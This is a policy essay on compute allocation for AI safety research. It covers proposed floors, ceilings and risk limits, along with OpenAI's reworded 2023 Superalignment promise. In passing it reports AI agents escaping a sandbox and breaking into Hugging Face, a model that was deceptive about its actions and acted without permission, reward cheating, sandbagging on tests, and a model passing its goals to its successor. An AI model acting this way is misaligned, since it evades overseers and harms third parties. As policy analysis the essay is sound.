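Greenblatt's formula shows why that matters. If labour is unchanged, cutting capability research from 66% of all compute, its share in the invented budget, to 5% would reduce progress to 31% of its former pace. Cutting it to an effective 10% would reduce progress only to 43%. Progress would probably slow more in both cases, because the formula counts coding agents as labour and they need capability compute too. The 5% is an assumption, for which the AI Futures Project gives no measurement.

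### Proposals since August 2026

By November, members of the AI Futures Project had changed the design. Dean and Larsen's proposal, whose invented budget appears above, caps capability research at 15 to 20% of compute and sets no minimum for safety. Its publication rule is also less demanding. Labs would randomly select about 30 projects outside capability research to describe, with larger projects more likely to be selected. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway AI development by a year.

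| Use of all compute | Invented lab, no limits | August minimums | November example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | at least 70% | 51% |
| Safety research | 4% | at least 25% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | not specified | 11% |
| Capability research, including reused customer sessions | 66% | at most 5% | 20% |
| Idle | 7% | not specified | 7% |

In the November example, capability research gives up 46 points of compute, of which 32 go to customers and 7 each to classifiers and safety research. The ceiling doesn't guarantee safety research even those 7 points, because a lab could comply by selling all the freed capacity. Although a ceiling limits how fast a lab can move, a floor is needed to ensure that safety research benefits.

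ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, does ask for a floor. The author, who writes under that name on the forum LessWrong, wants labs to commit 25% of compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The share would rise further with later models. ptd admits that 25% looks like "a bad joke" beside the AI Futures Project's plans, since 205 is close to the score at which that group expects AI to outperform top human experts. But ptd thinks labs might actually agree to it, and that it would set a useful precedent.

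Lawmakers and labs have shown less interest in floors, and none of the three proposals below sets aside a share of compute. The Frontier Act, which two House members introduced in July, would require transparency reports, safety frameworks and yearly compliance audits, according to Hashim's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Anthropic's draft bill covers testing, independent evaluators and government power to block dangerous releases, as The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the five principles for legislation that Amodei published on 30 November: risk assessments before training or internal use, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successor, and safety thresholds that a company must meet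 before going further.

The elections of November 2026 gave Democrats large majorities in Congress, but a floor still seems unlikely any time soon. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects the president's veto to be hard to overcome. He thinks some measures might still get enough votes to override it, including whistleblower protection, incident reporting and tighter export controls.

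### Where the numbers come from

The three best-known figures are fractions of different totals. OpenAI's 20% was a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, the one third is a share of research budgets, and the AI Futures Project's 25% is a share of all of a lab's compute. In the invented budget, where research takes up 68% of compute, a third of research compute would be 23% of the whole, so the one-third call is closer to the 25% floor than it looks. But if a lab followed the August minimums exactly, research would get 30% of its total compute, and safety would get 25 of those 30 percentage points, or 83% of research compute.

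None of the three groups based its share on an estimate of what safety research needs. Bengio and colleagues say only that their one-third should be comparable to spending on capabilities. OpenAI announced its 20% without a calculation of the work it would support. The AI Futures Project gives 70% and 25% as examples, which seem to reflect how little it wants to leave for capability research more than any list of safety projects. Its stated reason for starting at 5% is how much cheating a regulator could tolerate.

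An economic model comes closer to a derivation. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds on the AI Futures Project's estimates of risk and asks how a regulator should pay for more safety compute. The model's imaginary lab begins with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Gan assumes these shares, then caps the loss to customers at 11.5% of the service they would otherwise have had. The model values service by the square root of the compute behind it, so the customers' remaining compute is

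(1 − 0.115)² × 45% ≈ 35.2%

With capability research still at 50%, about 14.8% is left for safety. That figure depends on the cap, which is a policy choice. By the same arithmetic, customers would lose about a quarter of their service if the safety share were 25%.

If the lab spends more of the safety compute early on, the extra safety research in Gan's model lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, at the same cost to customers. But Gan fits the effectiveness of safety research to the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, so the result depends on that judgement and doesn't test it. Gan presents these as conditional scenarios.

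The model may be more useful for deciding where the safety compute should come from. When capability research takes up a large part of a lab's compute, giving up a little of it delays progress less. Gan finds that above a research share of about 64%, a lab loses less by taking the safety compute from capability research than from customers. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the compute for a safety floor at Anthropic should come at least partly from capability research, as the AI Futures Project proposes.

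A supporter of floors can reply that the exact number matters little at first. If safety research gets far too little now, 15% and 25% are both improvements, and regulators can correct the figure as they learn. Gan cites Anthropic's finding that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. Research accounts for roughly two thirds of the company's compute spending, so safety's share of the total was about 4%, slightly below even the AI Futures Project's opening floor of 5%. The reply is weaker for higher floors because, without an estimate of how much compute safety research needs, nobody can tell whether a lab at 25% is still doing too little or has begun to waste chips.

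ptd gives the most explicit reason for 25%, and it comes from another industry. Safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of the cost of building a nuclear power plant, and ptd takes the midpoint. The threshold of 205 also has a nuclear origin. The Chernobyl disaster did about $700 billion of damage, more than a hundred times as much as the costliest AI-enabled attack so far, which ptd puts at $3 to 6 billion. If danger doubles with every five points on the index, about seven doublings lead from GPT-6 Astra's 169 to roughly 205. ptd calls this heavily simplified and inaccurate.

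A more basic problem with the nuclear power comparison is that a plant's safety budget mostly buys equipment that keeps that plant safe, so it is more like a lab's spending on safeguard classifiers than its spending on safety research. The 20 to 30% was roughly what it cost to meet regulators' requirements for what a reactor had to withstand, rather than a target.

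## The case for judging safety by risk and results instead

A lab could spend a quarter of its compute on safety and still release a dangerous model if the research found nothing useful or managers ignored the findings. Another lab might spend far less and produce a safer model by training it more carefully. Among critics of compute shares, OpenAI's leaders say that safety is part of building a model well and belongs with the rest of the work, while some policy researchers would rather have regulators limit the danger a lab creates and let the lab decide how to use its chips.

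### Safety as part of building the model

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, answered him on X that weekend. Their reply, reprinted on a developers' forum as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, called for a "very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing, strong security and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They also said they would accept delaying a release if a model had not met their safety bar. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Major controversy erupts at OpenAI* (2024) notes that they gave few specifics about how OpenAI prioritised safety.

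OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the reasoning behind this position. The company doubts that anyone can foresee every problem from theory, so it moves in small steps, tests models before and after release, and learns from what it finds. A separate safety programme could use its computing power on problems that never arise and miss those that appear only in real use.

Reinforcement learning shows why safety work is hard to separate from the rest of training. If the model gets a high score by cheating, training teaches it to cheat. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the remedies OpenAI proposed in September 2026: cleaning up tasks that a model can exploit, penalising attempts to exploit them, and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders so that it doesn't learn to disguise its intentions. Most of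 these change how the lab runs its main training job, so a compute log would show nearly the same GPU-hours for a careful run as for a careless one.

Anthropic's chief executive similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the lab trains it, how well researchers can see inside it, and whether the lab will hold it back when something looks wrong. Of these, only seeing inside the model is mainly a matter of research.

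Brockman restated OpenAI's view in September 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that safety, security, alignment and capability each have their own standard to meet and should advance together. He also said that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment" in GPT-6 Astra, but gave no figure. OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to security work to strengthen its defences against cyberattack. A rule setting safety's share of compute would not have required this move, and figures for that share would not have included it.

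OpenAI's best evidence is its decision later that month to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra before release. The model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. The head of safety systems said it was more deceptive about its own actions and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to press reports quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Outsiders can learn more about how OpenAI treats a failed safety test from this decision than from the percentage of GPU-hours it spends on safety.

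But such decisions are rare, and between them the public has to take the company's word. A lab could halve its safety work and still say that safety was part of everything it did, and nobody outside could show otherwise. Brockman's "so much" is no easier to check than the "harmony" of 2024, whereas a compute share at least gives outsiders a number to question.

The feedback loop can also be slow, so that a company learns from a failure only after someone else has been harmed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to seal them off, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brockman's interviewer asked why OpenAI had warned in February that models were becoming capable hackers but had not tested its own sandbox properly. Brockman answered that the company had begun building a stronger sandbox early in the year, and that models had only recently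 become good enough to find many of the weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now cuts frontier training off from the live internet, monitors all internal use of models with tools, and has its strongest models try to break out, all changes made after the break-in.

Mowshowitz objects in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that learning by small steps assumes AI will change gradually. He thinks sudden changes have already happened and expects more, including some that reverse how models behave now. Learning from failure doesn't help if nobody can undo the first serious failure.

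### A ceiling on risk

Industries where a single failure can kill many people often require a safety case before work goes ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that labs should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to build as well as to release. The amount of compute a lab uses to support its explanation matters only if it makes the explanation more convincing.

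The AI Futures Project, which proposed the 25% safety floor, would ideally replace it with a limit on risk. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access to each lab as its employees have. Each assessor would estimate the chance that the lab causes an existential catastrophe, which the group defines as human extinction or permanent disempowerment, within a set period. The government would average the assessors' estimates for each lab, using the same weights for every lab, and require each lab's average to stay below a ceiling.

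The group's example is a ceiling of roughly 1% a month. It starts from an assumed 18 months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, it supposes, this period would carry a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly. Good regulation might cut that to 40% without letting China overtake. If three companies share the 40% equally, the monthly risk *r* for each satisfies

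(1 − *r*)^(3 × 18) = 0.60

and *r* comes to 0.9%. At full speed the same calculation gives about 2.5%, so each company would have to cut its monthly risk by more than half. The 18 months is the length of the period without regulation, however. If the rules stretched it by a year, a total risk of 40% would leave room for only about 0.6% a month. The group would also vary the ceiling over time, since it expects the early months to be less dangerous than the later ones.

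A 1% risk is still very high. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread over the hours in a month, 1% is about 14,000 times that rate, and the outcome would be much worse. The AI Futures Project agrees that the number is enormous but thinks labs might find it extremely hard to get the risk down to even 1%.

A lab under such a ceiling would have good reason to do things that a compute share doesn't measure. It might choose a training method that needs ten times the compute but is easier to oversee, since the lab could no longer go faster by taking more risk. It might also give one named person the authority to withdraw a model that behaves badly. If staff caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, the lab would have to withdraw the model until staff had a remedy, whereas a lab that only had to meet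 a compute share could leave it running.

### Why a constant share gains time too early

The AI Futures Project also argues that a fixed share gains most of its extra time too early. Extra time is most valuable late, when AI is more dangerous and can also do more to help with alignment and governance.

Suppose that limiting capability research to a fixed share of compute halves the pace of progress. Every stage of development then takes twice as long, and the longest stages gain the most. The later stages are short because by then AI is doing much of the research. The stage lengths below are invented but add up to the group's 18 months:

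| Stage | At full speed | At half speed | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates coding, people direct research | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| AI does most research | 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| AI overtakes top experts | 2 months | 4 months | 2 months |

Two thirds of the added time comes in the first stage and only a ninth in the last. Assessors enforcing a risk ceiling could let a lab move quickly through the first stage and hold it back in the last.

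This is an argument against a constant share, though, and regulators could raise the share as models improve. ptd's plan raises it, and the AI Futures Project's own plan would adjust the minimums as capabilities grow. The AI Futures Project also suggests a different kind of input rule, under which labs could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In its modelling, development would be faster at first than under the compute minimums and slower later, when a nine-month-old model is much weaker than the newest one. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a milder version. A qualified agency could extend it, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

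Extra time early on has some value too. The AI Futures Project points out that if a lab can't protect its models from theft or copying, staying longer at a lower capability level gives rivals less to take.

### Moving resources only after a threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded to the employees' letter of July 2026 with a proposal that would leave a lab's compute where it is until the lab crosses a risk threshold. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff away from that research. The lab could use them instead to serve customers and build new applications, or to make models safer and society more resilient.

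The idea builds on if-then commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains. A lab promises to have specified protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the lab would have to make sure consumers couldn't easily get it to do so. People can agree on what should happen when such a model arrives even if they disagree about how soon that will be.

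IFP's version has the same appeal. Someone who doubts that AI will soon automate its own development can accept the threshold because they expect no lab to reach it. A 25% floor would constrain labs from the first day, whether or not the danger was real. IFP acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that progress had sped up with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP doesn't think that AI research justifies a forced shift of resources yet.

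Amodei also prefers capability thresholds over limits on computing power. Diario TI reports that he would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. He would have a qualified government agency set the levels and does not propose any himself.

Waiting for a threshold is a problem if safety research takes a long time. A team that gets its chips only after the threshold is crossed can't produce a year's worth of results immediately, and capabilities may keep growing while it works. A small floor from the start, like the trial that the AI Futures Project recommends, would let some of that research begin earlier. IFP instead wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's centre for testing AI, to prepare by writing guidelines on how to move researchers and compute while keeping the companies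 in business. CAISI could also subsidise compute for the labs' alignment teams. But IFP asks for a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year, and even if the centre spent all of that on chips, it would add less than 1% to what Anthropic was spending on research, training and internal use in early 2026.

IFP's proposal is also less binding than its if-then form suggests. Under the guidelines it recommends, passing a threshold "would trigger consideration" of a shift, so officials could still decide against one. To move compute away from a dangerous activity, a government also has to know how much the lab was using for it. IFP wants companies to publish how they divide their compute among training, other research and customers, but it recommends against requiring this by law.

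### Safety cases that the labs write and judge

OpenAI adopted some of the language of safety cases the day its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misbehaviour. Their recommendations include tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and stopping the run if this recognition passes a set level, keeping records that nobody can alter, and pausing a run automatically when monitors detect a serious problem.

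Those are practical requirements, many of which an inspector could check. Mowshowitz wrote that they might not be enough but would put the company "miles ahead" if it fully carried them out. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers.

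By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and the safety committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. Both groups belong to OpenAI, so the organisation that wants to continue the run also judges the argument for continuing it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. This could make the cases easier to compare, but the body would cover its own founders' work.

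In their 2024 reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman described safety and capability as advancing in harmony. Their *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, goes further. They now see a reason to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", and propose a starting point for shared safety standards.

### How far to trust a risk estimate

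In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined the labs' early safety frameworks, mainly Anthropic's, and found no rigorous justification for their specific numerical risk thresholds. Kasirzadeh also wanted labs to be accountable when they wrongly rate a dangerous model as safe.

A 1% ceiling would also be hard to check against experience. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, they would still have about a 70% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe. If the true monthly risk were 0.1%, the chance would be 96%. Because a year without a catastrophe is likely in both cases, regulators would learn little from one about which assessors to believe.

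The AI Futures Project also struggles to say exactly what the assessors should estimate. AI could take power in many small steps, and governments might lose the ability to intervene long before a billion people had died. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, is more useful but vaguer, and harder to get everyone to accept.

Labs would have a strong incentive to press for lower estimates. If three equally weighted assessors put a lab's monthly risk at 0.5%, 1% and 3%, the average is 1.5% and the lab fails. If the lab then persuades the most worried assessor to lower their estimate to 1.4%, the average falls to just under 1% and the lab passes without making its models any safer. The assessor may have had good reason to reconsider, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

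A government could also bias the process by choosing assessors who are harsh on a company it dislikes. Compute shares are harder to manipulate this way. Capability thresholds fall between the two, because tests produce a number but a lab might train its model to underperform on them. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch most such cheating by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and having AI auditors search the lab's records.

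The AI Futures Project therefore favours risk ceilings in the long run but would start with simpler rules, such as minimum compute shares, while the government and the assessors gain experience. It warns that a badly run risk regime could crowd out rules that are harder to game. This order makes sense at present because a ceiling can't work without numerical risk estimates. METR publishes risk assessments that draw on inside information from several labs, but the AI Futures Project notes that they contain no such estimates. A minimum compute share could start sooner, though regulators would still need power to stop a dangerous model from a lab that had met it.

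Assessors would also want to know how a lab uses its compute. The AI Futures Project says that, for risk assessment, companies should share how they allocate compute, what safety incidents they have had, and whether they trained their models to look safer than they are.

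## Whether a promise of computing power shows commitment

Outsiders seldom see how a lab divides its compute, so they often judge its priorities by its promises. The best-known example is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to give safety a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. A company that cares little about safety can make the same promise as one that cares a great deal, and win the same goodwill. How much the promise shows about a company's commitment therefore depends on what the company would give up by keeping it or lose by breaking it.

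### How a costly signal works

The economist Michael Spence set out the basic argument in 1973, with education as his example. Employers can't tell in advance which applicants will be productive, and every applicant has a reason to claim they will be. Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit costs an unproductive worker 1 in effort and money, but a productive worker only ½, because they find studying easier.

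Either worker gains 1 in pay by studying. The unproductive worker spends *y* to complete *y* units of study, which isn't worthwhile if *y* is more than 1. The productive worker spends only *y*/2, which is worthwhile if *y* is less than 2. If employers ask for 1.5 units, only productive workers will study, so a diploma identifies them even if they learned nothing useful.

The diploma works as a signal because it is harder for one kind of worker to earn than for the other. If it were equally hard for both, either both would get one or neither would. Political scientists apply this reasoning to governments. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from the problem that people cannot credibly reveal private information when others can see that they have a reason to misrepresent it. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* gives economic sanctions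 as an example of a solution. Sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, so a government that cares little about the dispute won't impose them.

A lab gives up revenue when it assigns chips to safety research. That loss is easier to justify for leaders who want the research than for leaders who only want to look responsible, since the latter gain nothing but reputation. The difference shrinks when the research also improves the lab's products, because then even leaders who are indifferent to safety might fund it.

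### Four kinds of cost

In October 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions* by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who applied the theory to AI. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down, and they describe four kinds. The last column below applies each kind to compute:

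| Kind of cost | When the lab pays | An example with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public promise | Announcing a safety share |
| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever happens afterwards | Giving chips to an outside safety institute |
| Instalment cost | Repeatedly, for as long as the commitment lasts | Handing over a share every quarter and publishing the accounts |
| Reducible cost | At the start, but it can recover some of it | Buying a cluster for safety researchers that could later serve customers |

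An announcement like OpenAI's ties the company's hands. It costs almost nothing on the day. Later the lab either gives up the chips or takes the damage to its reputation. A lab that doesn't care about safety will compare the benefit of promising with the likely cost of being caught, and it gains from a promise it means to break if

benefit of promising > chance that outsiders can show a default × penalty if they do

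Suppose announcing a promise is worth $200 million to a lab because it helps hire and keep researchers, and proof that the lab broke the promise would cost it $1 billion in lost staff and trust. If outsiders have a 10% chance of proving a breach, the expected penalty is $100 million, so the indifferent lab gains by promising. At a 50% chance, the expected penalty is $500 million, and the lab does better to keep quiet. These figures are invented, but they show why a promise can be believable when a lab's compute use is visible, yet be almost no evidence of commitment when that use is hidden.

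It is hard to prove that a lab has broken a promise of computing power. A researcher knows what their own team received but may not know the company's total. Chips move between teams from week to week, so there may be no particular machine for outsiders to look for. If the promise is vaguely worded, the lab can also deny that it has broken it.

The penalty for breaking the promise may also be small. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that companies may view the costs of a signal differently than governments do. A president who backs down in public can lose an election, whereas a lab answers mainly to its investors, customers and staff. Of these, probably only some of the staff would leave over a broken promise of computing power for safety research.

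### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of getting AI systems that are much smarter than humans to do what humans intend. Alignment methods then relied on people judging a model's answers, and OpenAI expected those methods to fail once models did work that people could no longer judge.

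The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one. Other AI systems would help people assess its work during training. The team would then search its behaviour and internal workings for problems. As a final test, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods detected the misalignment. Once the automated researcher worked, OpenAI intended to run it with vast amounts of compute.

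OpenAI worded the compute promise in two ways in its announcement. Near the top, it offered "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to "this effort". Further down, it offered "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence.

Many people understood this as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. Leike himself wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post reported that the project would use a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute".

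Read literally, the promise is much smaller. The words "to date" fix the total at what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and its fleet has grown enormously since. OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. Suppose it triples every year from July 2023 to July 2027, and call the whole July 2023 fleet running for one year a fleet-year. The compute OpenAI uses over the four years is then

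∫₀⁴ 3^t dt = (3⁴ − 1) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 73 fleet-years

A fifth of the original fleet, running for all four years, comes to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 fleet-years, or 1.1% of the total.

Even the team didn't know whether that was the right reading. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said that nobody ever set clear metrics for the 20%. The promise could have meant 20% each year for four years, or 5% each year, or 1 or 2% a year at first and the bulk of it in the fourth year. The main readings compare as follows:

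| Reading | Fleet-years | Share of all compute used, July 2023 to July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of OpenAI's growing fleet | 14.6 | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 fleet in each of the four years | 0.8 | 1.1% |
| 5% of the July 2023 fleet in each of the four years | 0.2 | 0.27% |

The largest reading is 73 times the smallest, and faster growth would widen the gap. OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5-fold in H100-equivalents during 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimates. If it grew that fast for all four years, the middle reading would be only 0.3%.

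The word "secured" is also unclear, because a lab can sign a contract for chips long before they arrive. If OpenAI counted everything it had under contract in July 2023, the promised amount was larger than a fifth of the chips it was running at the time. OpenAI has not published the total it had in mind.

A fixed amount also becomes easier to spare as the fleet grows. This is what a fifth of the July 2023 fleet would take from OpenAI's compute in each year:

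| Year from July 2023 | All compute used (fleet-years) | Share needed for a fifth of the original fleet |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.8 | 11% |
| Second | 5.5 | 3.7% |
| Third | 16.4 | 1.2% |
| Fourth | 49.2 | 0.4% |

If OpenAI put off the entire 0.8 fleet-years until the fourth year, it would need only 1.6% of that year's compute. An indifferent lab would therefore wait, but a sincere one might too, because the team's plan needed the most compute at the end, when there would be an automated researcher to run. A low first-year allocation doesn't prove bad faith unless the team had good uses for more.

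### What the team received

The team did have uses for more compute, according to people who knew its work. About half a dozen of them told Kahn that it never received close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company's quarterly compute budgets gave the team far less. Researchers could ask for additional chips between budget meetings, called "flex" compute inside the company, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

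The team still produced some research, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One source said the shortage of chips blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. The company then disbanded the team, just over ten months after announcing it, and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25.

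Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to him, so his account gives only one side. Leike supported part of it under his own name, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder to do. The sources had a reason to stay anonymous. OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never tried to enforce it, and that the company was changing its exit paperwork. But while the provision was in force, it made a broken promise less likely to come to light, which made OpenAI's promises less credible.

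The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five of them said that access got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Altman with Sutskever's vote and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost its only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

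How to interpret the promise depends on when the shortage began. If it began in November, OpenAI's leaders may have been sincere in July, but delivery depended on one man's standing in the company. If it began right after the promise, they probably never planned to deliver. Both accounts could be partly right, since a shortage that "worsened" in November must have existed before.

An April 2026 *New Yorker* profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz suggested that the problem was there from the start. *OpenAI #16*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, relays its findings. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put the team's actual share at 1 to 2% of the company's compute. One of the team's researchers said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI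 disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

The reported 1 to 2% covers the team's ten months, while the 1.1% in the table of readings is an average over four years, with most of the compute coming at the end. During those ten months, OpenAI's fleet would have averaged about 1.6 times its July 2023 size, so a fifth of the July 2023 fleet would have been about 12% of the company's compute. A team with 1 to 2% had between a twelfth and a sixth of that. Even 5% of the July 2023 fleet would have been about 3%. Of the schedules the team considered, only the one that left most of the compute for the fourth year fits an allocation this low, and OpenAI disbanded the team three years before that year ended.

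Some of *The New Yorker*'s four sources may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may have fewer than ten sources between them. Still, the reports agree on the main fact, and OpenAI has never published a figure that contradicts them.

### How OpenAI later described the promise

In July 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. OpenAI replied that it had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" to AI safety over several years. It said it had always meant this for safety work across the company rather than for one team, and that it was still upholding the commitment.

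Altman made the same point on X on 1 August. His post, which appears in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*, commits the company to "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". The article itself reports this as "up to 20%", which turns a minimum into a maximum. Between 2023 and 2024, OpenAI's own wording had changed in three respects:

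| | Total | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | The next four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| Reply to the senators, 2024 | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | Several years | AI safety across the company |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Not stated | Safety efforts across the company |

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows the labs' safety commitments, called the reply to the senators "straightforward gaslighting". As far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had thought the compute was for the Superalignment team. He also complained that OpenAI hadn't corrected the senators' misunderstanding when they asked about 20% of its computing resources. Its answer didn't make clear that the promise was for 20% of only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, or that OpenAI could wait until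 2027 to use it.

He later corrected himself on who was to get the compute. OpenAI had promised it for work on superintelligence alignment, not to the team itself, and had said it expected many teams to contribute. He still thought the company had violated the spirit of the promise, because it refused the team chips without giving the team a plan for when it would get them.

The corrected view fits the announcement best. OpenAI was right that the promise was never for a single team. But in 2023 it also wrote that the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer and to deal with risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation. Under the 2024 wording, the company can count those existing efforts towards the 20%. It would have done much of that work anyway, so it gives up nothing by counting that work towards the promise.

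OpenAI's spending on monitoring shows how much the wider definition could include. In *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026 on the cost of the company's new safety monitoring. The figure matches the 20% promised in 2023 only by coincidence. But if OpenAI applied that overhead to a workload as large as its entire July 2023 fleet, the monitoring would use a fifth of that fleet's compute. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, such a workload was about a thirtieth of the total by August 2026. By Altman's 2024 wording, OpenAI could therefore supply compute at the promised rate by monitoring a small part of its operations, without doing any research on superintelligence. The monitoring may be worth the compute it uses, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it isn't what the company announced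 in 2023.

### The trial and a more recent promise

In spring 2026, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought some of the company's former safety staff and board members into court. Musk accused Sam Altman of betraying promises to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited the case to that dispute and told the lawyers it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

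Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a team that prepared for the risks of very capable AI, testified that OpenAI shifted its focus from research toward products while she was there. According to Piedmont Exedra, she learned at the end of 2024 that the company would dissolve her team and Superalignment. That date is probably wrong for Superalignment, since Kahn had reported its end in May. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that commercial AI products needed computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her reported testimony did not address the 20% promise.

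The jury rejected Musk's suit against OpenAI in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Since the case was about OpenAI's duties as a charity, the verdict doesn't settle whether the company supplied the computing power it promised.

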